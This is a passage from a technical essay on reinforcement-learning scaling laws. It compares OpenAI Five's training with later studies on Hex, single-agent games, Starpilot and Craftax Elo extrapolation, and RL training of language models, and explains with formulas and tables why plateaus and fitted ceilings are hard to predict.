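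The point about lessons also supports part of the objection. Using compute to find a good design is different from using it to train a given agent, and if finding the design was decisive, an eightfold increase in training alone would not have had the same effect. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have had to keep training the August 2018 version with its old network, settings and rules, and then compare it with the agent that beat OG, but it did not run that experiment.

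The prediction that more compute would have brought further improvement is plausible for Rerun, whose rating was still rising when its developers stopped training it. It is doubtful for OpenAI Five, which its developers said had plateaued. But Rerun stopped at 150 petaflop/s-days, so its results don't show whether the final design would have kept improving up to 770 petaflop/s-days.

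## How later scaling studies compare

OpenAI Five's skill curve shows what happened in one training run, while a scaling law should predict runs that nobody has done yet. To establish a scaling law, researchers train many agents on different compute budgets, fit a formula to the results and check its prediction against a larger run. They need the check because a formula with several adjustable numbers can fit almost any smooth curve.

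Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, want to use a scaling law before an expensive run to predict how good the agent will be, divide the compute between a larger network and more data, and choose the settings. Berner and colleagues had no such law relating skill to compute. The main run and Rerun had histories too different to treat them as points on the same scaling curve. The batch-size runs were a controlled series, but they measured the time needed to reach fixed ratings early in training. OpenAI did not fit a formula to the ratings or make a forecast that could be tested with a larger run.

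### Board games and one-on-one Dota

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, a self-play algorithm that searches through possible future moves. The best rating that any network reached at each compute budget formed a frontier. Along the rising part of this frontier, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. Formulas fitted to results on small boards also predicted the frontier on larger ones.

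Each Hex run levelled off, but the frontier kept rising until it reached perfect play. A plateau in one run is therefore compatible with a scaling law across many runs.

Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), they also checked whether their results depended on rating AlphaZero agents against one another. When they recalculated the ratings using only matches that involved game-solving programs, rating grew with network size at almost the same rate. OpenAI Five's rating pool had no comparable set of outside opponents.

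Many RL tasks have no opponent, and the average reward may rise unevenly with skill. In the shooting game Starpilot, for example, an agent earns 1 point per enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute with which any network in the same family can reach its score. If scoring 10 takes at least $10^{15}$ operations, every agent that scores 10 has an intrinsic performance of $10^{15}$.

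The researchers found that intrinsic performance $I$ approximately followed

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,r}} = \left(\frac{u}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{v}{E}\right)^{q}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, if $N$ stays fixed while $E$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not, so performance levels off at a plateau that only a larger network can raise.

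Hilton and colleagues tested the formula on one-on-one Dota 2 with LSTMs 8 to 4,096 units wide. They trained each size once, for 13.6 to 82.6 billion interactions. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.76, or nearly sixfold for every tenfold increase in compute.

These results cannot show whether skill keeps rising. The best agents' intrinsic performance equals their compute by definition, so a graph of one against the other is a straight line however much their play improves. The researchers therefore also fitted formulas relating TrueSkill to compute. In one, each extra point took about 55% more compute, but this formula did not hold at the higher ratings. They conjectured that their family of networks had a maximum attainable TrueSkill. Two formulas that included a maximum put it at 35 and 54 points, and the researchers had too little data from strong agents to choose between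 them. Their TrueSkill scale may not match OpenAI Five's.

### A tested prediction in two games

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Starpilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. Both are single-player games, so the researchers created matches by having two agents play the same set of games separately and counting the higher score in each game as a win. They calculated Elo ratings from the results, with random play set at zero.

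They first searched for good batch sizes and learning rates at small budgets. Then they trained networks of several sizes at each budget, repeating each run ten times, and fitted a line to the best ratings between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ operations:

$$\text{Elo}(C) = d\,\log_{10} C + a.$$

The slope $d$ is the number of points gained when compute increases tenfold. The researchers tested the line at 10 and 100 times the largest amount of compute included in the fit.

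| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo gained per tenfold compute | 241 | 224 |
| Predicted Elo at $10^{18}$ operations | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best Elo achieved at $10^{18}$ | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted Elo at $10^{19}$ operations | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Elo achieved at $10^{19}$ | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At $10^{18}$ operations, the prediction was slightly too high for one game and slightly too low for the other, with each error equivalent to about 6 percentage points in win rate. At $10^{19}$, both agents finished about 80 points below the prediction, or 11 percentage points in win rate.

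This is good accuracy for a hundredfold extrapolation, but progress may have begun to slow at the final step. With the network size given by the formula, the Craftax agent's rating rose from 2,063 at $10^{18}$ to 2,186 at $10^{19}$, a gain of 123 points compared with the 224 predicted by the line. The Starpilot agent gained 210 points compared with a predicted 241. The shortfall could also come from imperfect settings, because the researchers had enough compute to test only one configuration at the largest budget.

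The best batch size grew with compute $C$ in proportion to $C^{0.39}$ in Starpilot and $C^{0.26}$ in Craftax, so ten times the compute called for a batch about 2.5 times as large in Starpilot and 1.8 times as large in Craftax. This is consistent with the critical batch size rising during training, but most of the extra compute still went into larger networks and more updates. At $10^{17}$ operations, settings extrapolated from smaller budgets did nearly as well as the best settings in the search, scoring 32.0 points against 32.3 in Starpilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.

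Predictions based on average reward were much worse than those based on Elo. In Starpilot, a line fitted the average rewards well at small budgets but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, a line did not fit even the small runs, and its error at $10^{18}$ operations was very large.

In Craftax, a larger network was ahead of a smaller one at $10^{14}$ operations, behind at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and ahead again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this happened because agents first learned to fight and then learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more. Agents stopped fighting during this switch, so they could reuse part of the network for the new skill and had less need for a large one. The smaller network also saw more of the game for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law applies to every RL task.

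OpenAI Five also used over 6,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, even counting only its optimizers. Applying their line at that scale would mean extending it by almost four orders of magnitude, in a different game and with a different algorithm.

### The S-curve in language models

RL has since become a standard way to improve language models on problems with answers that a computer can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's pass rate, the share of its answers that are correct, changes with training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

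$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. A curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run and gave a ceiling of 64.5%. This extrapolation covered only a doubling of compute within the same run, so it was less demanding than the tenfold and hundredfold tests in Starpilot and Craftax.

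The ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. When the researchers fitted a power law to the same data, they got a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%, while the S-curve still gave 64.5%.

Batch size affected the ceiling as well as the speed of training. With batches of 512, 768 and 2,048 answers, the fitted ceilings were 60.5%, 61.0% and 64.5%. The researchers allowed an error of about 2 percentage points, based on three runs with identical settings, so the ceilings for the two smaller batches are indistinguishable. The advantage of the largest batch is probably real, although it comes from a single run. Larger batches were less efficient at first, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ rising from about 2,500 GPU-hours for a batch of 768 to 10,900 for 2,048.

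Larger batches may also have raised OpenAI Five's eventual skill level, which OpenAI's batch-size experiment did not measure. But results from language models are weak evidence about Dota.

Other changes to the training method also affected the ceiling. In an early version, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, though it made little difference in the final version. A plateau in one run may therefore be a limit of that training method rather than of RL. Rerun similarly passed the level at which OpenAI Five had stalled.

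### Dividing the compute

A larger batch can include more problems or more attempts at each one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice by measuring compute as the total number of answers that a model generates in training:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a batch, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem and $M$ is the number of updates. With a fixed budget, more attempts per problem mean fewer problems or fewer updates.

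The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, then leveled off. On easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it leveled off at about 512, and increasing it to as many as 2,048 did not help. On hard problems, it leveled off at a lower number, and many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved. The number of problems in each batch made little difference within a moderate range.

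Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly but levelled off early, while runs with more attempts kept improving for longer. The researchers think this is because extra attempts make the gradient less noisy and spread progress more evenly across problems. When they cut the problem set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts per problem fell from 512 to 256.

Khatri and colleagues had found that, with a fixed batch size, the number of attempts hardly mattered. But they tried only 8 to 32 attempts, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that performance can plateau because a developer uses extra compute for more updates when larger batches would help more.

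### Runs that stop before the bend

Some researchers use a simpler formula than the S-curve, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score:

$$R(C) = R_0 + k\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

This log-linear formula has no ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with the S-curve on two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

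The formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run trained on mathematics and coding levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues write that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond the compute budget of most runs.

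A fitted ceiling can therefore mean very little. For the mathematics run's score on one coding benchmark, the best-fitting S-curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, but the data contained almost no information about where that score would level off.

To see why, suppose a model's pass rate starts at 20% and follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 8,000 GPU-hours and $B = 1$. The last column of the table extends the gain between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours as a log-linear trend.

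| GPU-hours | True pass rate | Gain from last doubling | Log-linear forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.4% | – | – |
| 2,000 | 28.0% | 3.6 | – |
| 4,000 | 33.3% | 5.3 | – |
| 8,000 | 40.0% | 6.7 | – |
| 16,000 | 46.7% | 6.7 | – |
| 32,000 | 52.0% | 5.3 | 53.3% |
| 64,000 | 55.6% | 3.6 | 60.0% |
| 128,000 | 57.6% | 2.1 | 66.7% |
| 256,000 | 58.8% | 1.1 | 73.3% |

A developer who stops at 16,000 hours has seen gains grow or hold steady with every doubling, and has no reason to suspect a ceiling of 60%. Doubling again to 32,000 hours barely helps reveal it, because the result differs from the forecast by only 1.3 percentage points, which noise could easily hide. By 256,000 hours, the error is more than 14 points.

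### Plateaus in ratings and pass rates

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten, and any log-linear formula for it must eventually fail. The curve can also flatten well below 100%, as in the largest language-model run, which had a ceiling of 64.5%.

Elo and TrueSkill have no fixed maximum, but a particular game may have one. In Hex, Jones set perfect play at zero Elo, and the best agents reached it. Nobody knows what rating perfect play would have in Dota 2.

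The choice of measure can also make the same progress look different. Under the Elo formula, an agent that is $\Delta$ points ahead of its opponent wins with probability $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. Suppose that its rating rises by $d$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that it was level with a fixed opponent at compute $C_0$. Its win rate against that opponent is then

$$P(C) = \frac{1}{1 + (C_0/C)^{d/400}}.$$

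This is the language-model S-curve with a starting value of 0, a ceiling of 100% and $B = d/400$. At Starpilot's slope of 241 points per tenfold increase in compute, an agent would win 80% of matches with 10 times its opponent's compute, 94% with 100 times and 98.5% with 1,000 times. The win rate levels off as it nears 100%, while the rating keeps rising by 241 points with each tenfold increase.

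"No plateau" therefore means that a pass rate is not yet close to its ceiling, whereas for a rating it means that newer agents still beat older ones, even if each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.
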